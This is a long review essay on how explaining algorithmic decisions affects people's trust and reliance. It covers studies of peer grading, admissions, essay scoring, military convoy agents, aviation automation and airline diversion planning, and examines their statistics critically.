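Learners on the online course platform Coursera submitted an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from several peers. The algorithm combined the peer grades, correcting for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Earlier research had found that such corrections made peer grades about 30% more accurate, but most learners still thought their grade was a simple average. Kizilcec analysed the answers of 103 learners, each of whom saw one of three messages, chosen at random:

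- **Low transparency (39 learners):** the grade, with a sentence saying that it came from their peers.
- **Medium transparency (34 learners):** the grade, with a paragraph explaining that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for the peers' bias and accuracy.
- **High transparency (30 learners):** the same paragraph, plus each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec measured trust as the average of these four ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6. He counted a learner's expectations as violated if she had given her own essay a grade more than two points above the one it received.

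| Message | Mean trust, grade lower than expected | Mean trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the shortest message, disappointed learners trusted the system 1.16 points less than the others did. That gap closed when the message included the paragraph but returned when it included the raw grades. The effect of transparency therefore depended on whether learners were disappointed (p = 0.035 for the interaction). Across all learners, transparency had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.42).

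### Why raw grades might undo the reassurance

Kizilcec's explanation draws on two psychological theories. Dual-process theories of attitude change hold that people examine information closely only when they have a reason to, such as a disappointing grade. Procedural justice theory holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure behind it was fair. On this account, a disappointed learner reads the paragraph carefully and is reassured that the algorithm corrects for harsh graders. Seeing the raw grades as well would then confuse her or turn her attention back to the result.

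In an invented example, four peers give an essay 17, 16, 15 and 8 out of 20. The algorithm treats the first three graders as generous and the last as harsh, and changes the grades to 15, 15, 14 and 10. The learner gets their average, 13.5. If she has read only the paragraph, she may suppose that the correction protected her. If she also sees the numbers, she learns that one peer gave her an 8 and that a simple average would have given her 14, and understanding this may make her trust the system less.

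Kizilcec did not measure what learners paid attention to, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Learners who saw the raw grades rated their understanding lower than those who saw only the paragraph, which fits the idea that the numbers confused them. But Kizilcec suggests that some may have blamed their own lack of understanding because that was easier on their self-esteem than accepting the grade.

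In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied a similar sequence with 71 people in 23 groups, who used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Participants saw the result, then read how the algorithm worked, and then saw a table of everyone's preferences and allocations. They said in interviews that the description alone did not make them trust the algorithm or think the result fair.

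The table had mixed effects. One woman who thought she had received more than her fair share of items was reassured to learn that the other person had wanted only a few particular ones. Other people were content until they saw that someone in their group had done much worse. These reactions support Kizilcec's view that outcome data can undermine trust, though it can also build it. They also count against the view that a description of the procedure is reassuring in itself. That second point rests on the interviews, because participants rated fairness before reading the description and after seeing the table, but not in between.

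A chance to change the division consistently made it seem fairer. Only 22% of the groups changed it, but all of them considered the algorithm's division fair afterwards. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) likewise found that being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, whereas explanations made people feel better informed.

This limits how far the essay experiment applies to operators. The learners were subject to the algorithm's decisions but did not run it, so there was no reliance to measure. An operator can already override the system. She has to judge whether a particular output is wrong, and knowing that the procedure is fair does little to help her with that.

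### Is the relationship bell-shaped?

Kizilcec calls the result "initial evidence for a bell-shaped relation between transparency and trust". This pattern occurred only among disappointed learners, which some retellings leave out. For example, an article excerpted by The Living Library says that medium transparency raised trust significantly and high transparency "eroded it completely".

Each point on the curve is based on few people. The published statistics imply that about 20 disappointed learners saw the shortest message and about 15 saw the raw grades. If half of the middle group was disappointed, it included 17 such learners. Kizilcec compared disappointed learners with the others at each level, but did not report a test comparing the levels among disappointed learners alone. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 at about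 1.8 times its standard error and the fall to 2.77 at about 2.3 times. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2, so the evidence for the fall is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the rise, but both are uncertain.

The significant interaction does not settle the matter, because changes in both groups closed the gap. Trust was 0.70 higher among disappointed learners who saw the paragraph, but 0.48 lower among the other learners who saw it. By the same rough calculation, the second difference is 1.7 times its standard error, so it is almost as well supported as the first. Kizilcec concludes that transparency did not affect learners who got the grade they expected, but the paragraph may have unsettled them, since it was the first they had heard of their peers' bias.

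The messages differed in kind as well as amount. The middle one presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, and Kizilcec acknowledges that this may be necessary to get a positive response. A neutral paragraph of the same length might not have raised trust. The longest message added data about the learner's own result, so a longer account of the procedure without that data might have kept trust high. A researcher would need to test more levels of explanation, differing only in amount, to establish a curve.

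The trust measure also has a problem. It averages four answers, one of which is self-rated understanding, so a learner who found the numbers confusing would get a lower trust score for saying so. This can't plausibly explain the whole 0.95-point fall, because that one answer would have to drop by 3.8 points, which is most of its range. But another of the four answers is trust in the peers, and the learner had just seen the grade each of them gave her.

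### Understanding an admissions algorithm without trusting it more

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured understanding and trust separately. They recruited 199 people online and showed them an algorithm that sorted applicants for a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these groups could change a profile and see the effect on the decision, while the other two could only browse. In each pair, one group also saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the decision.

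Everyone then took a twelve-question quiz that tested, among other things, whether they could predict the algorithm's decisions. The control group averaged 4.63 correct answers and a trust rating of 4.46 out of 7. The table shows how the other groups' results differed from the control group's.

| Display | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable profiles, with chart | +2.87 | +7.07 | +0.05 |
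| Adjustable profiles, no chart | +2.31 | +5.23 | +0.24 |
| Fixed profiles, with chart | +1.34 | +2.71 | +0.24 |
| Fixed profiles, no chart | +0.55 | +1.06 | +0.02 |

The group that understood the algorithm best trusted it about as much as the control group did. None of the differences in trust was significant. Each has a margin of error of about half a point, so the study could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

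Participants' comments suggest why. Some disliked having a machine make such a decision at all, and one wanted to be able to "sell my case to the admissions officer directly". Knowing how the algorithm weighs test scores doesn't answer either objection. Others distrusted the algorithm because it used attributes whose names were hidden. The researchers had hidden the names so that participants couldn't answer the quiz from prior knowledge. Every group saw these attributes, so they don't bias the comparison, though they may have lowered trust overall.

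The result is compatible with Kizilcec's account. The algorithm was hypothetical and had not rejected any participants, so they had no disappointment for an explanation to relieve. The result also casts doubt on self-ratings as a measure of understanding. The chart raised quiz scores by about one question but did not significantly change how well people thought they understood the algorithm, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the algorithm was. The learners who saw their raw grades may similarly have understood the grading better than they said.

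### Later studies

There seems to be no direct replication of Kizilcec's experiment as of 2026, though several studies test parts of it. The closest in subject is *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023). Students received a general account of how an essay-scoring system worked, a statement of its accuracy, or no explanation. Neither explanation affected trust, but the difference between the grade students expected and the one they got had a large influence, as in Kizilcec's experiment.

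Other studies have found that explanation helps. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a 2026 conference paper, found that telling people about the method used to explain a language model's essay scores raised their trust. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) gave people explanations of an automated loan decision, with some receiving additional ones. The amount of explanation affected how adequately informed people felt, and those who felt better informed found the system more trustworthy.

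*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 155 programming students and a grader based on the language model GPT-4. One group read a statement about how the grader worked, answered questions on it, and saw the grader's past accuracy on each exercise. This group rated the grading as more accurate than the control group did (0.90 compared with 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2, p = 0.027), but was no more willing to let the grader mark their exams (0.78 compared with 0.84).

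The accuracy rating was the only one of nine survey answers to differ significantly, which could easily happen by chance. The students had also just read that the grader was about as accurate as a human, so some may have repeated what they had read.

Two studies outside grading tested whether the effect of transparency depends on expectations. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, asked 41 people to write about an emotional experience while a program rated how positive or negative the text was. Some saw only a dial with the overall rating, and the further the rating was from their own view, the less accurate they thought the program (a correlation of −0.90). Others also saw each word coloured by its effect on the rating, and for them the correlation was weak and not significant (−0.18). The explanatory paragraph in Kizilcec's study had similarly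 weakened the link between disappointment and distrust.

The coloured words made the program seem more accurate to people who strongly disagreed with its rating and less accurate to people who agreed. The drop was about 1.4 points for people who agreed exactly. These people could see individual mistakes. One had written "I was not thrilled", and the program had counted "thrilled" as a very positive word. The program did ignore context, so some of this loss of confidence made people's opinion of it more accurate.

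*Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), an experiment led by Yuan Sun, had three levels of transparency, as Kizilcec's did. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, a news release about the study, 227 single people used a fictitious dating site that said it normally produced five top matches. It then gave each person two, five or ten. The researchers decided who would be disappointed, so disappointment could not simply reflect a difference in personality, as it could have in the essay experiment. Learners in that experiment were more likely to end up in the disappointed group if they overrated their own work.

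Sun and colleagues found that a detailed explanation of the dating site's algorithm raised trust when the site delivered more or fewer than the five matches it had promised. A concise explanation worked better when it delivered exactly five. Disappointed users therefore responded well to the most detailed explanation, whereas disappointed learners in Kizilcec's experiment trusted the system least when they had the most information. The dating site's users got more detail about the algorithm, while the learners got a list of the marks that had disappointed them. This makes it more likely that the learners lost trust because of what the longest message contained than because of how much information it gave.

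## Military route-planning agents: the effects of reasons, predictions and uncertainty

Operators who accept or reject a machine's advice show how much they rely on it, which Kizilcec's learners did not. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared such decisions with ratings of trust in two experiments with a simulated military convoy. In the first, operators rejected the most bad advice when each recommendation came with a short reason. When the message also said how old the information was, they accepted more bad advice and reported more trust.

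### The convoy task

Sixty people, with an average age of 21, each supervised a convoy on three missions of about half an hour. The convoy consisted of the operator's own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. When the convoy approached a possible hazard on the planned route, such as dense fog or a roadside bomb, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour. Operators could accept the detour or keep to the planned route. They also had to look for threats in the vehicles' camera feeds and answer a commander's questions.

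RoboLeader recommended 18 detours over the three missions, and six of them were wrong. The operator had the information to catch these errors. Icons on her map marked possible hazards, and the commander reported by text message whether a hazard was real or had cleared. For example, if the map showed fog but the commander had reported that it had lifted, the convoy should have stayed on its route. However, a message arrived about every 30 seconds and many were for other units, so she could easily miss or forget a relevant one.

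Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 operators to each of three kinds of message from RoboLeader:

- **Recommendation alone:** a notice that RoboLeader recommended changing the route.
- **Reason:** the same notice with the hazard behind it, such as dense fog.
- **Reason and age:** the same notice and hazard, with the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report.

The map already showed everything in the reason. The reason probably helped by naming the hazard at the moment of decision, so the operator knew which of the commander's messages to recall. A convoy operator could check whether the stated reason still held, unlike the operator who could not see the shadows that misled the soldier detector.

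Wright and colleagues included the age of a report to encourage operators to judge the quality of the information instead of just responding to it. A report's age is neither a prediction nor a statement of confidence.

### The group that decided best trusted least

The table gives each group's average results. The trust scale ran from 12 to 84 and the usability scale from 8 to 56.

| | Recommendation alone | Reason | Reason and age |
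|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Usability | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

Operators who saw the recommendation with a reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the recommendation alone (p = 0.001) or with both the reason and age (p = 0.016). The differences in overall score are less certain. The rise from 14.10 to 15.70 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and the fall to 14.70 was not significant. Twelve of the 18 decisions involved good advice, so an operator who accepted every recommendation would have scored 12. All three groups nearly always accepted the good advice, which makes the overall score an insensitive measure of how well operators caught errors.

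Individual operators also differed widely. Of the eight who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six had seen no reasons. Of the 17 who accepted none, 15 had seen reasons, with or without ages. Operators who were good at mentally rotating objects made better use of the reasons than those who were not, but they had no such advantage in the other two groups.

Average trust was lower with reasons than with recommendations alone, and higher again when ages were added, the opposite of what Wright and colleagues had predicted. Trust was significantly lower in the group with reasons than in the group with reasons and ages (p = 0.029). It was also 4 points lower than in the group that saw only recommendations, but neither that difference nor the overall test across the three groups was significant. The finding that the best decision-makers trusted RoboLeader least therefore rests mainly on one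 comparison. The usability ratings are stronger evidence, because the group with reasons rated RoboLeader significantly less usable than either other group did.

The researchers' explanation is that reasons made operators more critical, so they trusted RoboLeader less and caught more of its errors. But catching errors could also have lowered their trust, because operators filled in the questionnaire after the missions. An operator who rejected five wrong recommendations would have noticed five errors, while one who accepted all five might have finished the experiment thinking that RoboLeader was hardly ever wrong.

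On either account, the group with reasons came closest to calibrated trust, although a designer relying only on the questionnaires would have rejected its display. Based on the averages, this group followed about 67% of the recommendations, which is the share that were right, compared with 80% in the group that saw only recommendations and 77% in the group that also saw ages. The group with reasons accepted 91% of the good advice and 19% of the bad, while the group that saw only recommendations accepted 93% of the good and 54% of the bad.

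### When operators knew more about the detour

In the first experiment, the experimenters told operators nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe as the planned route. In the second, with 60 new people, the map also showed hazards on the detour, so RoboLeader's messages were longer. Messages that gave reasons listed every hazard in the area and how heavily each had counted in the recommendation, such as high for a possible bomb, medium for a possible sniper and low for fog. The fullest version also gave the age of each report.

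| | Recommendation alone | Reasons | Reasons and ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Right decisions (of 18) | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Trust | 50.95 | 51.75 | 52.00 |

None of these differences between messages was significant. Wrong acceptances again rose when operators saw ages, but the increase of 0.60 was about 1.4 times its standard error. People who saw ages also made their wrong decisions somewhat faster than people who saw only reasons (12.65 seconds compared with 15.21, p = 0.055), which Wright and colleagues take as a possible sign of complacency. Wright's doctoral dissertation on the same two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), also concluded that ambiguous information appeared to encourage complacency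 in both, but the evidence from the second experiment is weak.

Operators who saw only recommendations caught more bad advice with the fuller map than in the first experiment, mainly because they rejected more advice of every kind. They accepted one wrong detour on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment, but they also rejected 3.75 good detours, compared with 0.85. Their overall score was slightly lower, so the fuller map does not seem to have made up for the missing explanation.

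The design of the map probably caused this. It gave operators one piece of information about the planned route and two about the detour, so they had more grounds for rejecting the detour. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their experiments can't be compared fairly. The second experiment therefore shows only that reasons made little difference to operators whose map already inclined them to reject the detour, not that reasons are useless to well-informed operators.

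Reasons may still have helped some people. The operators answered a questionnaire designed to measure how prone they were to complacency with machines. Among those who saw reasons, low scorers rejected more of the wrong recommendations than high scorers did, but there was no such difference among those who saw only recommendations. This would make sense if reasons help only operators who are willing to check them. However, only five low scorers saw reasons without ages, and the first experiment found no such effect.

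### Predictions and uncertainty

The convoy messages did not include predictions or RoboLeader's level of uncertainty. Several related studies added this information, which belongs to the third level of the SAT model. In her review, Bhaskara compared three of these studies, by Mercado, Stowers, Selkowitz and their respective colleagues.

In the studies by Mercado and Stowers, participants directed several unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent proposed a Plan A and a Plan B, and the participant chose between them, taking into account the commander's aims and each vehicle's speed, coverage and equipment.

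Mercado and colleagues used three displays. The simplest showed the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The third added uncertainty by making the affected wedges and vehicle icons transparent and listing the uncertainties in text, such as how fog would affect speed.

When the display included reasons, participants accepted good advice 87% of the time, an increase of 11 percentage points. Adding uncertainty raised this to 89%, which was not a significant further gain. These figures cover only good recommendations, but a statement of uncertainty should be most useful for spotting bad ones. Trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, and participants rated the displays with reasons and uncertainty as more usable.

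Stowers and colleagues compared displays that added predictions and uncertainty in separate steps. One display gave the agent's reasons, including how it weighed time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Another added a forecast of how well each plan would do on those four measures. The most detailed display also identified a source of uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made about it. In one example, it was uncertain how long a search would take, and the agent assumed that the vehicles would find the missing man quickly.

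Participants accepted good advice most often with the fullest display and least often when it showed only reasons. Stowers and colleagues did not report whether these differences were statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that predictions and uncertainty help. Usability ratings fell when the display included uncertainty, but Mercado's participants had found this information helpful.

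Participants in the other two studies watched a small robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. They answered questions about what the robot was doing but had no advice to accept or reject. Selkowitz and colleagues first displayed the robot's status and location, then added an icon for its reasons, then its predicted use of resources, and finally uncertainty. Red blocks represented predicted resource use, and a half-transparent block represented uncertain use. Situation awareness improved when the display showed reasons and predictions, but not when it also showed uncertainty. Reasons raised trust, but uncertainty did not raise it further.

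In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested an earlier version of the robot's display on 45 students in three groups of 15. The first group saw the current state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications, in green, yellow or red. The second group also saw why the robot's condition changed, through coloured zones on the map that marked dangers such as shelling or rough ground and advantages such as clear radio reception. The third group saw all of this, as well as a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and an indication of which zones were uncertain.

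Boyce and colleagues measured trust before and after the session. On one scale, it rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the group with zones. It fell from 54.6 to 52.7 in the group that saw only the robot's condition, and from 61.5 to 60.1 in the group with forecasts. The changes differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly, and a second trust scale showed no effect. Usability averaged 78.4 out of 100 with zones, 70.4 with forecasts and 66.5 with neither, but these differences were not significant. The researchers say the study is best treated as a pilot.

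### Why the trust results conflict

| Study | What operators did | When reasons were added | When more was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Chose between plans | No rise in trust | Trust rose with uncertainty |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Watched a robot | Trust rose | No further rise with uncertainty |
| Boyce and colleagues | Watched a robot | Trust rose over the session | Trust fell slightly over the session with forecasts and uncertainty |
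| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Accepted or rejected detours | Trust fell, but not significantly | Trust rose significantly with ages |
| Wright and colleagues, second experiment | Accepted or rejected detours | No significant change | No significant change |

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The groups in the convoy and robot studies had only 15 or 20 people each, and trust ratings vary a lot from person to person. With samples that small, a real, moderate effect will often not be statistically significant, and a significant effect may be due to chance.

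The tasks also gave people different grounds for trust. Operators who accept or reject an agent's advice have a chance to discover its mistakes, and a display that helps them do so may lower their trust for good reason. People who only watch a robot have less chance to notice its mistakes, so a display that explains what it is doing may simply make it look competent. This could explain why giving reasons raised trust among people who watched a robot but not among people who made decisions, though five experiments are too few to test the idea.

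Reporting uncertainty may both lower and raise trust. If an agent reports uncertainty only when it is likely to be wrong, operators should trust it less at those moments and more at others. A questionnaire at the end of the session averages the two effects, so the result depends on how often the agent reported uncertainty and whether that uncertainty turned out to be justified. Rating trust after each recommendation would be more informative.

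### Stakes and checking

Unlike these studies, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) varied how much a mistake would cost. Participants had to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from an imperfect aid, and a payment scheme made some decisions riskier than others. They could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money.

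When the risk was high, participants checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display made them check less but did not make their decisions more accurate.

Checking less was reasonable in that experiment because accuracy did not suffer, but it could be dangerous when the display and the recommendation depend on the same faulty data. If an agent recommends a vehicle because it has the wrong distance, a display of its reasoning will show that wrong distance, and the reasoning will look sound. Operators can find the error only by checking another source. In the first convoy experiment, RoboLeader's reason was useful because operators could compare it with the commander's messages, which did not come from RoboLeader.

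### Too much information, or information nobody could use?

Wright and colleagues give two explanations for the rise in wrong acceptances when operators saw ages. In some places they write that the extra information overwhelmed operators. In others they attribute the rise to ambiguity, because they had told operators what the ages meant but not how to use them. The distinction matters to designers because shortening the message could reduce overload, but resolving the ambiguity might take a longer message.

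The age of a report could be ambiguous because some reports go out of date faster than others. Suppose that fog has a 20% chance of clearing in any hour. A report of fog is then 80% likely to be true after one hour, 41% after four and 26% after six. A bomb does not clear by itself, so a six-hour-old report of one is nearly as reliable as a new one. An operator who has no rule for how quickly each kind of report goes out of date must invent one during the mission, and she may well leave the matter to the agent. The age can also mislead her, because an hour-old fog report looks fresh even if the commander announced ten minutes ago that the fog had gone.

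The results of the first convoy experiment fit ambiguity better than overload as an explanation. The age added only a few characters to a one-line message. Overall workload did not rise, and operators took about 8 seconds to decide with every kind of message. Compared with operators who saw only reasons, those who also saw ages answered questions about their surroundings better. They also reported less time pressure and frustration, though these two differences do not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set for testing six aspects of workload separately.

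Wright and colleagues suggest that these operators had disengaged from the routing decisions and so had attention to spare. Ambiguity could explain this, since people might give up on information they couldn't use. Overload could also explain it, because people can cope by abandoning part of their work and then feel less pressure. Measures taken over a whole mission can't distinguish these explanations.

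If overload caused the reversal, the second convoy experiment should have produced a larger one, because its longest messages listed several hazards, each with a weight and an age. The researchers predicted that people who saw those messages would accept more wrong recommendations than their counterparts in the first experiment, but they accepted fewer (1.50 compared with 2.65). However, the map in the second experiment had made operators more willing to reject every detour, which would hide some of the effect. Adding ages increased wrong acceptances by less than in the first experiment, but the difference between the two increases is only about 1.2 times its standard error. In one sign of overload, people who saw the longest messages spotted fewer threats in the camera feeds than people who saw reasons without ages (40.3 compared with 47.7, p = 0.052).

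The multi-vehicle studies are evidence against the simplest overload account, in which any added information does harm. Mercado's participants were no worse at accepting good advice when they also had to read a display of uncertainty. In that study and in Stowers's, the uncertainty was described in words, and some of the descriptions were easy to act on. For example, if an agent's plan depends on finding a missing man quickly, an operator who knows that the search area is large has a specific reason to prefer the other plan. Bhaskara found little effect of transparency on response time or workload across the studies she reviewed, although trained pilots have sometimes reported a higher workload with fuller displays.

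The results of an earlier study by Wright and three colleagues (2015) are harder to explain by ambiguity. Participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and tried to use as few resources as possible. The most detailed display added a bar graph of how each choice would affect the total resources used. This information seems clear and relevant, but Bhaskara reports that participants performed worse with it. They already had coloured routes, text boxes and another graph, and may have been unable to take in more information.

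Information can also be clear but useless for the task. Boyce and colleagues asked participants which parts of the display they had found useful. Of the 15 people with the fullest display, 12 named the icon for the robot's current condition and three named the zones. Nobody named the forecast or the markings for uncertainty, although everyone had received about 45 minutes of training. The experiment's questions were mostly about the present and the past, such as which resource had last run down, so participants had little use for a forecast.

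Another possibility is that operators take seeing a report's age as evidence of quality, so the recommendation looks more precise and better supported than it is. This would explain both the higher trust in the first convoy experiment and the extra wrong acceptances, even if operators were not overloaded or confused.

One experiment could separate these explanations. All the operators would see the hazard behind each recommendation, and one group would see nothing else. A second group would also see ages, with no instructions, as in the original experiment. A third would see the same ages after learning how quickly each kind of hazard tends to clear. A fourth would see a meaningless number of the same length, such as a message code, presented as a routine part of the report. If training reduced wrong acceptances, ambiguity would be the likely cause. If the message code increased wrong acceptances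 as much as the ages did, the cause would be the clutter or the false impression of precision, and teaching operators to interpret ages would not solve the problem.

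## Pilots and nuclear operators: what professionals gained and lost from more information

Few studies of transparency have involved professional operators. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies from safety-critical fields and found only four that tested experts. Two of the four tested ordinary car drivers, one tested airline pilots and one tested licensed nuclear operators. Army researchers have since added a study of military aviators.

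Professionals might gain less than novices from extra information because they already know where to find it, or they might gain more because they know how to use it. The airline pilots trusted a flight planner more when its recommendations came with odds and reasons. The military aviators' trust ratings barely changed, and the nuclear operators performed better with only some kinds of information.

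### Military aviators and a panel about workload

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, for *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 technical report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, doing four tasks at once in a laboratory. They had to put out warning lights within five seconds, retune radios when they heard their call sign, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level.

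An automatic system could take over any of these tasks, but it performed them about as well as a novice, so handing everything over was not always the best choice. The system estimated the aviator's workload using a model of 192 combinations of tasks rather than sensors on the aviator's body. It picked the task whose removal would help most when the estimate crossed an upper limit, and picked a task to give back when the estimate fell below a lower one.

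Vogl and colleagues varied the display and the method of handing over a task. The opaque display had only the switches for automating each task. The transparent display added a panel with a graph of the estimated workload, the limits that triggered a handoff, and settings that let the aviator partly change how the system made decisions. With voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the system made the change automatically, and the aviator could not start or stop the automation.

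The panel therefore showed aviators why the system proposed to take or return a task. It did not show how well the system would do the task or when it was likely to make a mistake, which aviators needed to know to decide how much to trust it.

The researchers expected the transparent display to lower workload and raise awareness and trust. They report that it instead raised workload (p = 0.002) and had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098), and that comprehension and projection were better with the opaque display (p = 0.005). They recommend opaque displays as the default in flight, with more transparent ones for training or on request.

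### What the aviators' scores show

Some of these conclusions do not fit the averages that Vogl and colleagues published. Before the analysis, they reversed the sign of each performance score so that a higher number always meant more workload. The table shows the scores with their original signs, so higher efficiency and monitoring scores mean better performance.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
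|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Monitoring the lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |

Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and monitoring differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the transparent one. Workload ratings hardly differed (p = 0.765). To measure projection, the researchers froze the simulation and asked what would happen next. Projection scores were more than twice as high with the transparent display. Only comprehension was worse with it, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.78.

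Vogl and colleagues may have read the reversed performance scores as if higher still meant better. That would explain their conclusion about workload but not the one about projection, because they did not reverse the projection scores. The error could also be in the published averages. Until the researchers resolve the conflict, the p-value of 0.002 is evidence that the panel affected the workload measures, but not that it made the work harder. The finding that the panel reduced comprehension is more reliable, since the text and the averages match.

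The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The battery imitates the number of things a pilot must do at once, but not the motion, danger or complexity of a flight. Trust may take longer to develop than four short sessions allow. The study compared only two displays, so it can't show whether a smaller panel would have worked better than either. Because the panel let aviators adjust the system as well as observe it, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of information from the effect of control.

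### Choosing when to hand over a task

Handoff had a clearer effect on trust than the display did (p = 0.002). Vogl and colleagues measured trust by combining questionnaire answers with how much aviators used the automation and how much they looked at tasks while the system was doing them. They counted less looking as more trust.

Most of the effect came from how much aviators looked at the fuel task while the system was running it. They spent an average of 26% of their looking time on it with forced handoff and 13% with voluntary handoff. This was the only one of the seven trust measures that differed significantly on its own (p = 0.049). Ratings of trust in the system's performance did not differ significantly, averaging 3.95 with forced handoff and 4.19 with voluntary.

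The researchers think pilots trusted the system less because they saw forced handoffs as a loss of authority. This fits the experiment on dividing goods, in which people found the algorithm's division fairer when they had a chance to change it. But the pilots also had a practical reason to watch the fuel. If the system can return a task at any moment without the pilot's consent, it makes sense for the pilot to keep track of how full the tanks are. A pilot who chooses when to take the task back can look away until then.

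A researcher could test whether the need to be ready or a loss of authority better explains the difference by adding a forced handoff with several seconds' warning. If pilots then looked at the fuel task as little as they did with voluntary handoff, the need to be ready would be the better explanation.

Voluntary handoff had other advantages. Average comprehension was 0.84, compared with 0.64 when the system made the changes (p < 0.001). One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated during the round, which someone who had worked the switches could answer more easily. Scores on the radio task were much higher, at 69 compared with 44.

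Voluntary handoff requires the operator to decide on every suggestion, sometimes when they are busiest, and a pilot who has lost consciousness can't decide at all. Vogl and colleagues would therefore keep forced handoffs for emergencies such as an imminent collision. They would also have the system justify the takeover and give the crew a quick way to regain control.

### Airline pilots and a diversion planner

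*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) studied a NASA program called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours, acted as a ground operator who had to find new landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure. The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft based on factors such as weather, runway length, crosswind, terrain and how many people lived beneath the approach.

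Each pilot worked through six scenarios, two with each of three displays. The simplest display showed the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance. The second added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%. The most detailed also showed the reasons for that estimate at each phase of the flight. The best option had at least an 80% chance of success for half of the aircraft, and between 40% and 65% for the others.

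Trust ratings rose with transparency (p < 0.05). They were lowest when pilots saw only the recommendation and highest when they saw the reasons. Pilots looked up the weather broadcast or approach chart behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, but 28% to 44% of the time when they also saw the chance of success (p = 0.015).

Showing pilots the chance of success changed how often they checked. Adding reasons made almost no further difference, although the pilots rated the planner most trustworthy when it gave reasons.

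When the planner showed a high chance of success, pilots looked at other airports for about 38% of aircraft, compared with 74% when they saw no estimate (p = 0.018). When the chance was low, they looked at other airports for more than 70% of aircraft, whichever display they used.

Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the planner's estimate of risk but doubted that it had found the best airport. The content of the explanations may have contributed to this doubt. A pilot who learned why one runway had a 55% chance of success still wouldn't know whether the next one had 50% or 70%. She could request that figure, but only for one runway at a time.

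The evidence that transparency made pilots agree with the planner more often is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. For aircraft with a safe option, pilots accepted 79% of recommendations shown alone and up to 95% of those shown with more information. For riskier diversions, acceptance ranged from 73% to 86%. The overall effect of transparency on agreement was not significant (p > 0.10), but the study could easily have missed a real effect because it had 12 pilots and they nearly always agreed with the planner.

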